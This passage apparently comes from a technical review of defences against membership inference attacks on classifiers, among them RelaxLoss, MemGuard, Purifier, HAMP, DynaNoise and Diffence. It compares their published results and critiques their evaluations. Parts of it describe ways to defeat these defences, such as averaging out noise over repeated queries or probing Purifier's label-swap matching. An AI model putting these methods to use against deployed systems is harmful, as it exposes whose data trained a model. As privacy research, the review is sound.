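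A second test used adaptive attackers, who trained their own models with RelaxLoss at the same α and tuned their thresholds on those models. The table shows the most accurate adaptive attack on each model and how the same kind of attack did without the defence. The last column, calculated from the published training and test accuracies, is for an attacker who guesses "member" whenever the predicted label is right.

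| Data and network | α | Accuracy on new data, undefended → RelaxLoss | Attack accuracy, undefended | Adaptive attack, RelaxLoss | Correct-label rule, RelaxLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 1 | 70.5% → 73.8% | 87.3% | 56.0% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 0.4 | 73.8% → 74.4% | 80.7% | 68.2% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet20 | 3 | 33.2% → 35.1% | 92.6% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 0.5 | 41.4% → 41.4% | 97.5% | 84.2% | 79.2% |
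| CH-MNIST | 0.2 | 77.1% → 78.4% | 67.1% | 56.6% | 55.9% |
| Texas100 | 2.5 | 52.3% → 55.3% | 79.0% | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Purchase100 | 0.8 | 89.1% → 89.1% | 65.7% | 56.0% | 55.4% |

RelaxLoss still reduced leakage on every model, and by a lot on all except VGG11, a network without the shortcut connections of a ResNet. On CIFAR-100, VGG11 with RelaxLoss classified 99.7% of its training images correctly and 41.4% of new ones, almost the same gap as before. The adaptive attack was 84.2% accurate, compared with 50.0% for the attacker with the old thresholds. Even the correct-label rule, which requires no tuning, would have been 79.2% accurate.

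That rule also does slightly better than the best adaptive attack on three of the seven models. Chen and colleagues left out label-only attacks because they considered them strictly weaker than those they included. Their adaptive results therefore understate what a simple attacker could achieve, though only by a point or two.

The gains in accuracy on CIFAR-10 started from a low baseline. The undefended models were right on only 70.5% and 73.8% of new images, compared with 88% for the model that Khalil and colleagues attacked and about 90% for Carlini and colleagues' models. The main reasons are probably the small training set and the lack of data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). A model that overfits this badly has a lot to gain from almost any method that limits overfitting. Chen and colleagues found that RelaxLoss still worked on CIFAR-100 with augmentation, but it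 doesn't always improve accuracy. *Defending Membership Inference Attacks via Privacy-aware Sparsity Tuning* (Zhang, Hu and Wei, 2024) later reported 67.8% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model with RelaxLoss and 68.4% for an undefended one.

The eight rival defences were early stopping, dropout, label smoothing, the confidence penalty, self-distillation (training a second model on the first one's predictions), DP-SGD, adversarial regularisation and MemGuard, which adds noise to the confidence vector. No rival did well on every kind of data:

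- DP-SGD was the strongest rival on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even with so little noise that its ε was meaninglessly large. At similar levels of protection, RelaxLoss was more accurate by about 16% and 12% in relative terms.
- The confidence penalty matched RelaxLoss on the tissue images.
- Label smoothing was the strongest rival on Texas100 and Purchase100. At moderate levels of protection it was more accurate than RelaxLoss, but it often couldn't bring the attacks down to chance.

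Chen and colleagues got a good result for label smoothing on Texas100, whereas *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* found that smoothing increased leakage on the same data. Chen and colleagues tried the full range of smoothing weights and reported AUC, while the other paper reported a true-positive rate for a model with mild smoothing. The results could both hold if heavy smoothing hides most members and mild smoothing exposes some of them.

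Adversarial regularisation trains the model against a simulated attacker, a second neural network that learns to recognise members from the confidence vector. The model's loss includes a penalty each time the attacker succeeds. This method requires extra records to serve as non-members, and it slows training. It worked well against neural network attacks but poorly against attacks that use thresholds on loss or entropy, as Song and Mittal had already found. RelaxLoss avoids this problem because it doesn't train against any particular attacker.

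Chen and colleagues also checked whether the averages hid more exposed groups. For the most exposed of the 100 classes, RelaxLoss lowered the AUC of the loss-threshold attack from 0.999 to 0.761 on Texas100 and from 0.875 to 0.722 on Purchase100. Both classes were still much more exposed than the average record.

### The convex-concave loss

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Privacy Risk in Membership Inference by Convex-Concave Loss* that gradient ascent can lower accuracy, because repeatedly reversing direction can make the parameters oscillate around a good solution without settling there. Their method spreads out the losses using descent alone.

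Cross-entropy is a convex function of the confidence p, which means that it gets steeper as p falls. Training therefore puts most effort into the worst records and pulls the losses together. Liu and colleagues mix in a concave term, which gets steeper as p rises:

loss = w × (−ln p) + (1 − w) × (−p − p²/2)

The weight w sets the balance. A second version uses −eᵖ as the concave term. For the quadratic version, the gradient with respect to the model's raw scores is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

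w + (1 − w) × p(1 + p)

With w at 0.5, the push on the correct label's score is:

| Confidence p | Cross-entropy | Multiplier | Convex-concave loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 1.36 | 0.14 |

The push at 10% confidence is nine times as strong as at 90% with cross-entropy, but less than four times as strong with the convex-concave loss. The losses on hard records therefore take longer to fall to the level of those on easy records, and the losses stay more spread out.

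In the formal argument, if the confidence has a mean of 1 − e and a variance of v, the average cross-entropy loss is at least e + (e² + v)/2. Reducing the variance lowers this bound, whereas for a concave loss a higher variance lowers the average loss. A lower bound doesn't prove how training will behave, so Liu and colleagues also tested focal loss, which they describe as more convex than cross-entropy, and found that it produced a smaller variance in the training losses on CIFAR-10.

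Unlike RelaxLoss, this method sets no floor on the training loss. Its combined loss, like cross-entropy, is lowest at 100% confidence, so the protection depends on training not reaching that point. Some of the protection on CIFAR-10 could also come from how Liu and colleagues scaled the loss. They multiplied it by 0.01, which makes weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, a hundred times stronger relative to the loss.

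All the attackers in the experiments were adaptive. On CIFAR-10, among models at least as accurate as the undefended one, the quadratic version cut the loss-threshold attack's advantage to 18.4 percentage points, compared with 29.7 for dropout, the best competing defence. The paper reports this as a 62% reduction, but 18.4 is 62% of 29.7, so the reduction was 38%.

Liu and colleagues compared overall performance using the harmonic mean of accuracy and one minus the strongest attack's advantage. With w fixed at 0.5, the quadratic version raised this score from 0.273 to 0.487 on CIFAR-100, but only from 0.858 to 0.868 on purchase records. They acknowledge that the method doesn't remove the trade-off between accuracy and protection.

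Their theory also has a problem at low false-positive rates. Suppose the losses follow normal curves, with standard deviations σ_M for members and σ_N for non-members, and the non-members' average is higher by g. At a false-positive rate f, the loss threshold has

TPR = Φ((zσ_N + g)/σ_M)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value for which Φ(z) = f. Liu and colleagues conclude that raising σ_M reduces the attacker's advantage. That is true only if zσ_N + g is positive. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, z is −3.09, so g would have to be more than three times σ_N. If g and σ_N are both 1, raising σ_M from 0.5 to 1 increases the true-positive rate from 0.0015% to 1.8%. Real losses aren't normally distributed, but the formula gives no reason to expect that a wider spread protects the people whom an attacker can identify with confidence.

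### Why matching averages may not stop a reference-based attack

RelaxLoss controls the average loss of a batch, but a reference-based attacker doesn't need the average. Suppose a developer trains with α at 1.0, and members and non-members both end up with an average loss of about 1.0. One member is a mislabelled photograph. The model's loss on it is 1.5, but would have been 6.0 if the model hadn't trained on it.

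An attacker with a single loss threshold sees a loss of 1.5, which is worse than average, and has no reason to suspect membership. A LiRA attacker can use reference models to estimate what loss to expect for this photograph. On LiRA's scale, a loss of 1.5 becomes a score of −1.25 and a loss of 6.0 becomes −6.0. If member and non-member scores both have a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood ratio is about 79,000. Even if only one candidate in a thousand is a member, the attacker can be almost 99% sure about this one.

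Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, found this pattern in real, undefended image classifiers. The members that LiRA identified most confidently had a high average loss in models that hadn't trained on them, but training had lowered their loss in the target model to the level of easy records.

They also derive how much a single threshold misses. Suppose that training on a record lowers its loss by δ, whichever record it is. The loss on a given record varies from one training run to the next with standard deviation σ_w, and the records' average losses vary because some are harder than others, with standard deviation σ_b. If these variations follow normal curves, LiRA can separate members from non-members by δ/σ_w standard deviations. A single threshold separates them by only

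δ / √(σ_w² + σ_b²)

With δ and σ_w both at 1, the results are:

| Spread between records, σ_b | Single threshold, AUC | Single threshold, TPR at 0.1% FPR | LiRA, AUC | LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 1.8% | 0.76 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.28% | 0.76 | 1.8% |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.17% | 0.76 | 1.8% |

Spreading the records' losses further apart makes a single threshold nearly useless but has no effect on LiRA. Chen and colleagues measured how much losses vary across records within one model, which doesn't show whether RelaxLoss weakens a reference-based attack. To weaken such an attack, RelaxLoss would have to make the loss on the same record vary more between training runs, or change less when the model trains on that record.

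RelaxLoss may well do some of both, since gradient ascent could make each run less predictable and a higher target loss can be reached with less memorisation. If the standard deviation in the photograph example were 2 instead of 1, the likelihood ratio would fall from 79,000 to about 17. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. They left out the version of the loss attack with a separate threshold for each record because it took more computation and improved results little or not at all. That fairly describes its average accuracy, but its advantage is at low false-positive rates.

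A developer can't easily replace the full attack with an estimate of its success based on the losses alone. Dodd and colleagues estimated LiRA's true-positive rate this way. Their typical error was under 4 percentage points for undefended image classifiers, but about 6 points for a mixed set of models, half of which used RelaxLoss. An error that large could hide most of the leakage that matters at a low false-positive rate.

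### Later methods

Privacy-aware sparsity tuning (PAST), proposed by Zhang and colleagues, also tries to close the gap in average loss between members and non-members, but does so after ordinary training has finished. It first calculates how strongly each parameter affects this gap. In a CIFAR-10 model, the most influential 20% of parameters accounted for 89% of the total effect. PAST then trains the model for another 20 to 50 passes with a penalty that pushes those parameters towards zero and has little effect on the rest. A developer can apply it to an existing model, but has to set aside some records to serve as non-members.

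On CIFAR-10, PAST reduced the AUC of the loss-threshold attack from 0.719 to 0.535 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point, to 67.4%. Zhang and colleagues also ran LiRA and RMIA with 32 reference models, and report that PAST balanced accuracy and protection better than RelaxLoss or the other defences they tried. But an attacker with access to the model's parameters could still do well. One gradient-based attack had an AUC of 0.981 without PAST and 0.796 with it.

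They then tested the 500 members that were easiest to identify in an undefended model. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attack found 50% of them with RelaxLoss and 34% with PAST, and the two models were almost equally accurate. Random guessing would have found 5%. Both defences helped these members but left many of them exposed, as the example of the mislabelled photograph would suggest. These figures may understate the risk to the most exposed records, because the records that are easiest to identify without a defence aren't necessarily the easiest to identify with one.

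Other recent work changes the loss to block a specific attack. Some services return an explanation with each prediction, such as a map of the pixels that mattered most. An attacker can hide those pixels step by step and watch the model's confidence fall, which tends to happen faster for members. *TIER* (Sharma, Fok and Thing, 2026) simulates this attack during training and penalises the model when hiding important pixels changes its predictions a lot, or when the fall in confidence varies widely between records.

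On a set of German traffic signs, the attack found up to 37% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% without TIER, and at most 0.15% with it. The model's accuracy on new images fell only from 75% to 74%. Accuracy fell further on other data. On CIFAR-100, TIER cut the attack's accuracy from 79–87%, depending on the type of explanation, to about 59%, but the model's own accuracy fell from 48% to 42%. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy fell by seven points. Sharma and colleagues compared TIER with DP-SGD and MemGuard but not with RelaxLoss, so it isn't clear whether a general-purpose relaxed loss would have stopped the same attack with a smaller drop in accuracy.

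## Purifying the model's outputs

RelaxLoss and PAST change the model, so the developer has to retrain it or train it further. A developer with a finished model can instead change its outputs. Most defences of this kind use confidence masking, which doesn't affect accuracy on new data because the predicted labels stay the same.

The unchanged labels also limit the protection, because guessing "member" whenever the model's label is correct works as well as before. If the model is right on 100% of its training records and 60% of new ones, this rule is correct 70% of the time. When every attack tested on a masked model with such a large gap appears to reach only 50%, the tests must have left out this simple rule.

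### MemGuard: noise that fools a classifier

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) is designed to defend against attackers who train a neural network to recognise members from the confidence vector. Like other classifiers, such a network can be misled by small, carefully chosen changes to its input, so MemGuard makes such changes to the confidence vector before returning it.

The defender can't know which network the attacker will use, so they train their own on the target model's confidence vectors for known members and non-members. MemGuard then processes each query in two phases.

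1. It searches for the smallest change to the vector that makes the defender's network give a 50% probability of membership. The result must still be a list of probabilities with the same label on top.
2. It adds this change with probability p and otherwise returns the true vector. The defender sets a budget for the average distortion, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities, and p is the budget divided by the distortion of this particular change, up to a maximum of 1.

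Suppose the true vector is (90%, 6%, 4%), and the defender's network assigns it a 90% probability of coming from a member. The nearest vector to which the network assigns 50% is (60%, 25%, 15%). The distortion is 0.30 + 0.19 + 0.11 = 0.60, so with a budget of 0.3, MemGuard makes the change half the time. The average membership probability is then 70%, and lowering it to 50% would require a budget of at least 0.6.

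Jia and colleagues aim for 50% because an attacker who knew that the defence always made members look like non-members could reverse every guess. They also fix the random choice for each record by deriving it from a rounded version of that record, so the same query always gets the same answer. Otherwise, an attacker could repeat the query, see both vectors, and often work out from their frequencies which was the true one.

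Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on the datasets Texas100, CH-MNIST (tissue images) and Location (places people visited). One attack, NSH, named after its inventors Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, trains neural networks on the confidence vectors and correct labels of known members and non-members. It was 81.1% accurate against the undefended model on Location. Jia and colleagues report that when MemGuard distorted the confidence vectors by an average of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 2, all their attacks did no better than guessing. These included two adaptive attacks, one that rounded the probabilities and another that trained its network on vectors with MemGuard's noise.

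But the Location model was right on 100% of its training records and 60.3% of new ones, so the correct-label rule would still have been 69.8% accurate. NSH receives the correct label and could in principle have learned this rule, so its failure shows a weakness in how the attacker trained the network. On Texas100, the rule would have been 74.2% accurate. *Neighborhood Blending* (Zafar, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) quotes Song and Mittal's almost identical results for threshold attacks against MemGuard, 69.1% on Location and 74.2% on Texas100.

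MemGuard is also slow because it solves a small optimisation problem for every query. In a later comparison, a model with MemGuard took over 7,000 times as long to answer as an undefended one.

### Prediction purification: redrawing every vector

Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, replace the search with a single pass through a second neural network. This network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. The defender trains it on the target model's confidence vectors for a reference set, made up of records that the target did not train on. Its loss is

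(distance between the original and rebuilt vectors) + λ × (cross-entropy between the rebuilt vector and the predicted label)

where λ controls how strongly training favours keeping the label.

Once the autoencoder is trained, every confidence vector passes through it. The autoencoder compresses each vector, so the output keeps the typical pattern for its label and loses much of the detail specific to the record. Because the autoencoder was trained only on non-members, it reconstructs members' vectors in patterns typical of non-members. The vectors for each label cluster more tightly, whether or not they came from members.

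Adding a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real vectors from rebuilt ones, can improve the result. The autoencoder learns to make the two harder to tell apart. The full version also trains the autoencoder against another network that tries to reconstruct the input from the output. The defender discards both added networks after training.

The reference set can be too large as well as too small. On Purchase100, an attacker who trained a copy of the purifier was 52.8% accurate when the defender used 40,000 reference records and 54.2% accurate when the defender used 60,000. Yang and colleagues suggest that with more data the autoencoder rebuilds the vectors more exactly, including the detail it was meant to remove. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that the purifier protects against the attack because it rebuilds the vectors imperfectly.

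Prediction purification lowered accuracy on new data by less than 0.4 percentage points and increased answering time by 64% on average. On Purchase100, it cut the accuracy of the NSH attack from 70.4% to 58.1%, almost the same as the 57.9% from the correct-label rule. The attacker could therefore learn hardly more from the purified probabilities than from the label alone. Lowering attack accuracy below that of the correct-label rule requires changing some labels.

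### Purifier: scattering the vectors and swapping labels

*Purifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), by some of the same researchers, does change the labels. The 2020 method pulled all the confidence vectors together, but the 2022 paper found that members' vectors already clustered more tightly than those of non-members. An attack called BlindMI exploits such differences by measuring distances between sets of vectors. Purifier therefore scatters members' vectors to resemble those of non-members.

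It does this with a conditional variational autoencoder. "Variational" means the network adds random noise to the compressed version of the vector before rebuilding it, and "conditional" means it also receives the predicted label. By training on non-members, the network learns which vectors are typical for each label despite the noise. When it processes members' vectors, the noise breaks up their tight cluster, and the network rebuilds each vector in a form typical of non-members.

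A label swapper then gives some members their second-ranked label instead of the first. The developer chooses these members at random, in the proportion

swap rate = (training accuracy − test accuracy) / training accuracy

On FaceScrub530, a set of photographs of 530 people, the undefended model correctly labelled 100% of its training images and 77.68% of new ones. The swap rate is the difference, 22.32%, or about 6,700 of the 30,000 training images. Swapping the predicted labels of these images makes them all wrong, which should reduce training accuracy to 77.68%. Measured accuracy was 77.58% on training images and 77.52% on new ones, so a correct label no longer helped to identify training images.

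Purifier stores the target model's original confidence vector for each chosen member so that it can recognise them later. It compares the vector for each query with the stored vectors and swaps the label if it finds a close match. The choice of members is permanent, so an attacker can't expose the swapping by repeating a query.

The two purification papers used the same undefended models for their main tests, so their methods can be compared. The Mlleaks attack in the table trains a single reference model and uses its confidence vectors to train a neural network to recognise members.

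| Data and defence | Accuracy, training → new data | NSH attack | Mlleaks attack | Correct-label rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, none | 100% → 84.36% | 70.36% | 64.43% | 57.8% |
| Purchase100, MemGuard | 100% → 84.36% | 62.28% | 57.86% | 57.8% |
| Purchase100, prediction purification | 99.96% → 84.17% | 58.13% | 51.31% | 57.9% |
| Purchase100, Purifier | 86.59% → 83.23% | 51.71% | 50.09% | 51.7% |
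| FaceScrub530, none | 100% → 77.68% | 69.34% | 75.04% | 61.2% |
| FaceScrub530, MemGuard | 100% → 77.68% | 62.48% | 60.06% | 61.2% |
| FaceScrub530, prediction purification | 99.97% → 77.49% | 58.14% | 60.40% | 61.3% |
| FaceScrub530, Purifier | 77.58% → 77.52% | 51.56% | 51.04% | 50.0% |

Purifier also limited BlindMI to about 51% or less, and an adaptive version of Mlleaks, designed with knowledge of the defence and its reference data, to about 50%. The label swapper was essential against attacks that used only labels. On CIFAR-100, one such attack had an AUC of 0.667 against the undefended model, 0.663 with the autoencoder alone and 0.498 with the swapper added.

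Answering a query took 18 times as long as with the undefended model, compared with 7,000 times as long for MemGuard and 1.6 times for the 2020 method. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the delay to searching the index. It added about 282 seconds for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, or about 6 milliseconds each, which many services could accept.

### Costs that test accuracy doesn't show

Purifier lowered accuracy on new Purchase100 records by only 1.1 points, but test accuracy barely reflects its label swaps because it makes them only for training records. On Texas100, the undefended model was right on 79.2% of its training records and 50.9% of new ones. This gives a swap rate of 35.7%, the share of patients in the training data who would get the model's second choice if someone submitted their record again. The wrong answers would matter most for a system that people use on the records it trained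 on, such as face recognition that checks staff against their enrolled photographs.

The index creates a second risk, because anyone who stole it along with the model could run a candidate's record through the model and search the index for the resulting vector. A match would be strong evidence of membership, so the index has to be as secure as the training data.

Purifier also needs a reference set of data that the developer could otherwise have used to train the model. For FaceScrub530, Yang and colleagues trained the model on 30,000 images and set aside another 10,000. A separate set may be unnecessary, since training the autoencoder on the target model's own training records raised the NSH attack's accuracy on Purchase100 only from 51.7% to 52.3%. But the autoencoder's data must resemble the model's training data. The face model's accuracy fell to 40% when the researchers trained its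 autoencoder on CIFAR-10 images.

An attacker may also be able to exploit the matching step. Yang and colleagues report that Purifier accurately recognises altered FaceScrub530 images when the alteration is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store is about 0.004. If matching fails for changes of that size, an attacker could submit a photograph twice, once slightly altered, and compare the labels. Different labels would suggest that the photograph was a member whose label Purifier had swapped. An attack that measures how much an image must be altered to change its label still had an AUC of 0.62 against Purifier on this dataset, down from 0.77 without it.

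The larger gap in the evidence is that Yang and colleagues did not test LiRA or report how many members an attack could find at a low false-positive rate. Swapping labels at random makes members and non-members equally likely to be classified correctly on average, but not for each individual record.

| | Hard photograph | Easy photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct label if not a member | 5% | 99% |
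| Chance of a correct label if a member, before swapping | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of a correct label if a member, after swapping | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Likelihood ratio for a correct label, after swapping | 15.5 | 0.78 |
| Likelihood ratio for a wrong label, after swapping | 0.23 | 22 |

A correct label on the hard photograph is still strong evidence of membership, although swapping lowers the likelihood ratio from 20 to 15.5. The label on the easy photograph was almost no evidence before swapping, but a wrong label is now 22 times as likely if the photograph is a member, because almost any model that hadn't trained on it would label it correctly. An attacker with reference models could therefore use the swaps to find members that they couldn't have identified from the undefended model. The correct-label rule's fall to 50% doesn't rule out this attack, but it would take an experiment to measure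 how often the attack works.

### HAMP: keeping only the order of the labels

HAMP, the defence from *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, changes both the model's training and its output. Training combines a confidence penalty with soft labels whose entropy the developer sets to a large fraction of the maximum. With 100 classes and entropy at 95% of the maximum, the soft label assigns a probability of about 13% to the correct class and about 0.9% to each of the others.

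On Purchase100, this training raised the average entropy of the model's predictions from 0.389 to 4.485 for members and from 0.576 to 4.490 for non-members, close to the maximum of 4.61. Further training in this direction would have reduced accuracy, so HAMP makes the remaining change to the output.

1. It generates a random input, such as an image with random pixels, and runs it through the model. The model usually has low confidence in such inputs.
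2. It sorts the probabilities from the random input and assigns them to the labels in the order of the real prediction, so that the top label gets the highest probability, the second gets the next highest, and so on.

For example, if the real vector is (85%, 5%, 10%) and the random input gives (20%, 30%, 50%), HAMP returns (50%, 20%, 30%). Only the order of the labels comes from the user's record. Repeating the query reveals no more, since the order stays the same and the numbers are random. An attacker would learn just as much from a service that returned the ranked labels without numbers.

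That would arguably be better for honest users too, because a doctor who sees "50%" may take it as the model's confidence in a diagnosis when the model actually gave that score to a meaningless image.

HAMP was tested more thoroughly than the other output defences discussed here. The tests used nine attacks, including LiRA with 128 reference models, on five datasets. The reference models copied the whole defence, including the rearranged outputs. Without a defence, the most successful attack on each dataset found an average of 13.48% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With HAMP, the average fell to 0.8%, still eight times the rate from guessing. Accuracy on new data fell by an average of 0.46 percentage points and by at most 1.1.

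Part of this is due to the training step, which also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the gap fell from 26.7 to 9.5 points. But on Location, a gap of 21.9 points remained, so the correct-label rule would still be right 61% of the time.

### DynaNoise: more noise for confident predictions

Forough and Haddadi, in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2026), propose a method called DynaNoise that can be added to any classifier without training anything. It assumes that confident predictions are more likely to reveal membership and gives them more noise. For a prediction with entropy H over k labels, the risk score is

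R = 1 − H / ln(k)

which is 0 when the probabilities are evenly spread and 1 when a single label has all of them. DynaNoise adds normally distributed noise to the model's raw scores, with variance

σ² = σ₀² × (1 + λR)

With λ at 2, for example, a completely confident prediction gets noise with three times the variance of the noise added to an evenly spread one. DynaNoise then divides the noisy scores by a temperature T above 1, so the probabilities computed from them are less extreme. Unlike MemGuard and HAMP, it can change the top label, but this rarely affected accuracy in the experiments. Each query needs very little extra computation.

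To compare defences, Forough and Haddadi introduced a score called MIDPUT, which is

(average reduction in attack success) − (reduction in the model's accuracy)

Both terms are fractions, so a defence that lowers attack success from 60% to 50% and accuracy from 80% to 78% scores 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. They averaged over six attacks. Their CIFAR-10 results include the following:

| Defence | Model accuracy | Loss threshold | Shadow-model attack | "LiRA" | MIDPUT |
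|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 61.8% | 63.9% | 61.0% | – |
| MemGuard | 78.8% | 61.1% | 61.2% | 58.9% | 0.0095 |
| RelaxLoss | 78.9% | 58.5% | 56.7% | 59.1% | 0.0559 |
| HAMP | 74.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0665 |
| DynaNoise | 78.1% | 52.2% | 50.5% | 53.4% | 0.1035 |

DynaNoise has the highest score, but its lead over HAMP is smaller than it appears, because applying the formula to the published accuracies gives HAMP 0.0765 instead of 0.0665. On ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, DynaNoise scored only 0.0252, and the loss-threshold attack was still 59.4% accurate, compared with 60.0% without a defence. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, HAMP scored 0.0708 and DynaNoise 0.0414.

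Averaging over attacks can hide a serious weakness, because a real attacker will choose the best attack. A defence that reduced the success of five attacks by 12 points each and left the strongest untouched would still average a 10-point reduction. MIDPUT also treats a point of attack success as equal to a point of accuracy, and it ignores whether an attacker can identify some members with few false positives. Forough and Haddadi themselves say that conclusions about security should be based mainly on the results for individual attacks.

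Those individual results are also weak evidence, because the attackers didn't adapt to the defence. Whichever defence was in use, the loss attack flagged records with a loss below 0.5 as members, and a similar attack flagged those with a confidence above 90%. As in the main RelaxLoss test, fixed thresholds can put every record on the same side, which probably explains HAMP's score of exactly 50.0% on all six CIFAR-10 attacks.

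Dividing the scores by a temperature T gives especially little protection against an attacker who adjusts the threshold. With two labels and T at 4, a confidence of 99% becomes 76%, and 90% becomes 63%. Both are below the 90% threshold, but a threshold of 70% separates them as well as before. Forough and Haddadi found that raising the temperature reduced attack success more than changing either noise setting, which suggests that part of DynaNoise's apparent protection comes from attackers' misplaced thresholds.

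The LiRA test doesn't resolve this. It pooled the losses of three reference models, trained without the defence, to fit one curve for members and another for non-members. Without separate curves for each record, LiRA also applies a single rule to all records, and it did slightly worse than a simple loss threshold on the undefended CIFAR-10 model.

HAMP also looks much worse here than in its designers' tests. On ImageNet-10, it reduced accuracy from 79.6% to 65.9%. Forough and Haddadi used fixed settings for HAMP, while its designers tuned them for each dataset, so poor tuning may explain some of the lost accuracy.

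Forough and Haddadi acknowledge two further weaknesses in DynaNoise. It isn't designed to stop label-only attacks, and it draws new noise for each query, so an attacker can average the noise away. The logarithms of the returned probabilities are the noisy scores divided by T, plus a constant that is the same for every label. Averaging these logarithms over 100 identical queries reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a tenth. The developer can prevent this by storing the first answer and returning it each time, but an attacker might still get new noise by altering the record slightly.

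### Neighborhood Blending: answering with other people's vectors

Neighborhood Blending makes non-members look like members, the opposite of Purifier's approach. For each submitted record, it finds similar training records with the same predicted label and returns the average of their confidence vectors, so the output always comes from members. The predicted label can't change, because a label that ranks first in every vector also ranks first in their average.

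Zafar and colleagues usually average the confidence vectors of five records and publish the result. They choose the records at random with the exponential mechanism, which favours records closer to the query, and prove that this choice is ε-differentially private. The proof doesn't cover the published average or the model that produced the vectors, which was trained without differential privacy. Each new query also uses up more of the privacy budget.

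Closeness also matters less when ε is small. The proof assumes that every record lies within a distance of 1 from the origin, so no two can be more than 2 apart. The paper's formula then gives the nearest possible record at most e^(ε/2) times the weight of the farthest in the random choice. At ε = 1 this ratio is 1.65, so the "neighbours" are nearly a random sample of records with the same label. At ε = 10 it is 148, and closeness matters much more, but a member's closest match is their own record, which would then be more likely to appear in the average.

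In Zafar and colleagues' experiments, the defence worked best on models that leaked heavily. On Purchase100, it cut the accuracy of a shadow-model attack on a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, from 97.9% to 51.3%. For a neural network on Location, attack accuracy fell from 76.6% to 49.7%. Most of the simpler attacks, based on confidence, entropy and modified entropy, were close to 50% accurate against the defended models. The defence was less effective for an image network on CIFAR-10, where the shadow-model attack's accuracy fell only from 70.7% to 61.8%.

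The purification paper cites LiRA but does not test it, and some of the attacks it does test did worse than the correct-label rule, which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. The paper's neural network for sorting shopping records into 10 classes was right on 100% of its training data and 92.65% of new records. The correct-label rule would therefore be 53.7% accurate with or without the defence, but the paper's shadow-model attack on the defended network was only 50.4% accurate. The difference is small here, but it would be larger for models with a bigger gap between their accuracy on training data and on new records.

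The returned probabilities can also be badly wrong. For the random forest on the 10-class shopping data, the defence changed the predicted label's probability by an average of 34 percentage points. The changes probably make the model look overconfident, because it is usually more confident on the training records whose probabilities the defence averages. Suppose a model gives a new patient's scan a 55% probability of pneumonia, while five similar scans from its training data average 97%. Neighborhood Blending would return 97%, and a doctor would have no reason to order another test.

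## Purifying queries and training data

The output defences act after the model has processed the user's exact record, which triggers unusually high confidence if the record is a member of the training set. A developer can instead alter the record before the model processes it, or alter the training data so that the model never fits the original records closely.

### Diffence: answering about a reconstruction

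*DIFFENCE* (Peng, Naseh and Houmansadr, 2023) replaces each submitted image with a close reconstruction. The model has not trained on the reconstruction, even if it trained on the original, so some of the extra confidence it shows on training images should disappear.

1. It adds random noise to the image.
2. A diffusion model removes the noise, which produces a similar image with different fine detail.
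3. It repeats this to make several reconstructions, 30 in the main experiments, and discards any that the classifier labels differently from the original.
4. It picks one of the rest and returns the classifier's confidence vector for it.

The noising formula is

x_T = √ᾱ_T × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_T) × noise

where x₀ is the original image and ᾱ_T falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noising steps T rises. The main experiments used 160 steps. With the standard noise schedule, this multiplies each pixel by 0.87 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.49, on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1.

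Noise hides fine detail first because fine detail is the weakest part of the signal. Any image is a sum of waves, with slow waves forming the broad shapes and fast waves forming textures and sharp edges. In most photographs the slow waves are far stronger, but the noise is equally strong at every frequency. If a slow wave has strength 20, a fast one 0.2 and the noise 0.5, the noise barely changes the slow wave but swamps the fast one. The diffusion model then has to generate new detail that fits the remaining shapes.

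The rule for choosing a reconstruction depends on what the defender knows. Peng and colleagues convert the classifier's highest probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), as LiRA does with the correct label's probability.

- A defender who has some known members and non-members looks for the range of scores in which the two groups' distributions are most alike. Diffence picks a random reconstruction from that range, or the nearest one if none falls inside it.
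- A defender who has only known members uses the range from their lowest score to their average.
- A defender who has neither picks at random.

Suppose the classifier is 99.9% confident that a photograph shows a cat, and the chosen range is 1.5 to 3, or about 82% to 95%. It classifies four reconstructions of the photograph as 97% cat, 93% cat, 88% cat and 60% dog. Diffence discards the reconstruction classified as a dog, and the 97% one falls outside the range, so the user receives the vector for either the 93% or the 88% reconstruction.

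### What Diffence adds to other defences

Peng and colleagues tested Diffence alone and on top of other defences, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives averages over the three datasets for the strongest attack, where the defender has some examples known to be members and some known to be non-members. SELENA is a training defence explained below, and HAMP here refers only to that method's training step.

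| Model | Change in accuracy, points | Attack accuracy, without → with Diffence | Attack AUC, without → with Diffence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 77.7% → 65.4% | 0.791 → 0.681 |
| HAMP | −0.2 | 76.1% → 65.1% | 0.790 → 0.676 |
| RelaxLoss | +1.0 | 73.8% → 64.8% | 0.758 → 0.671 |
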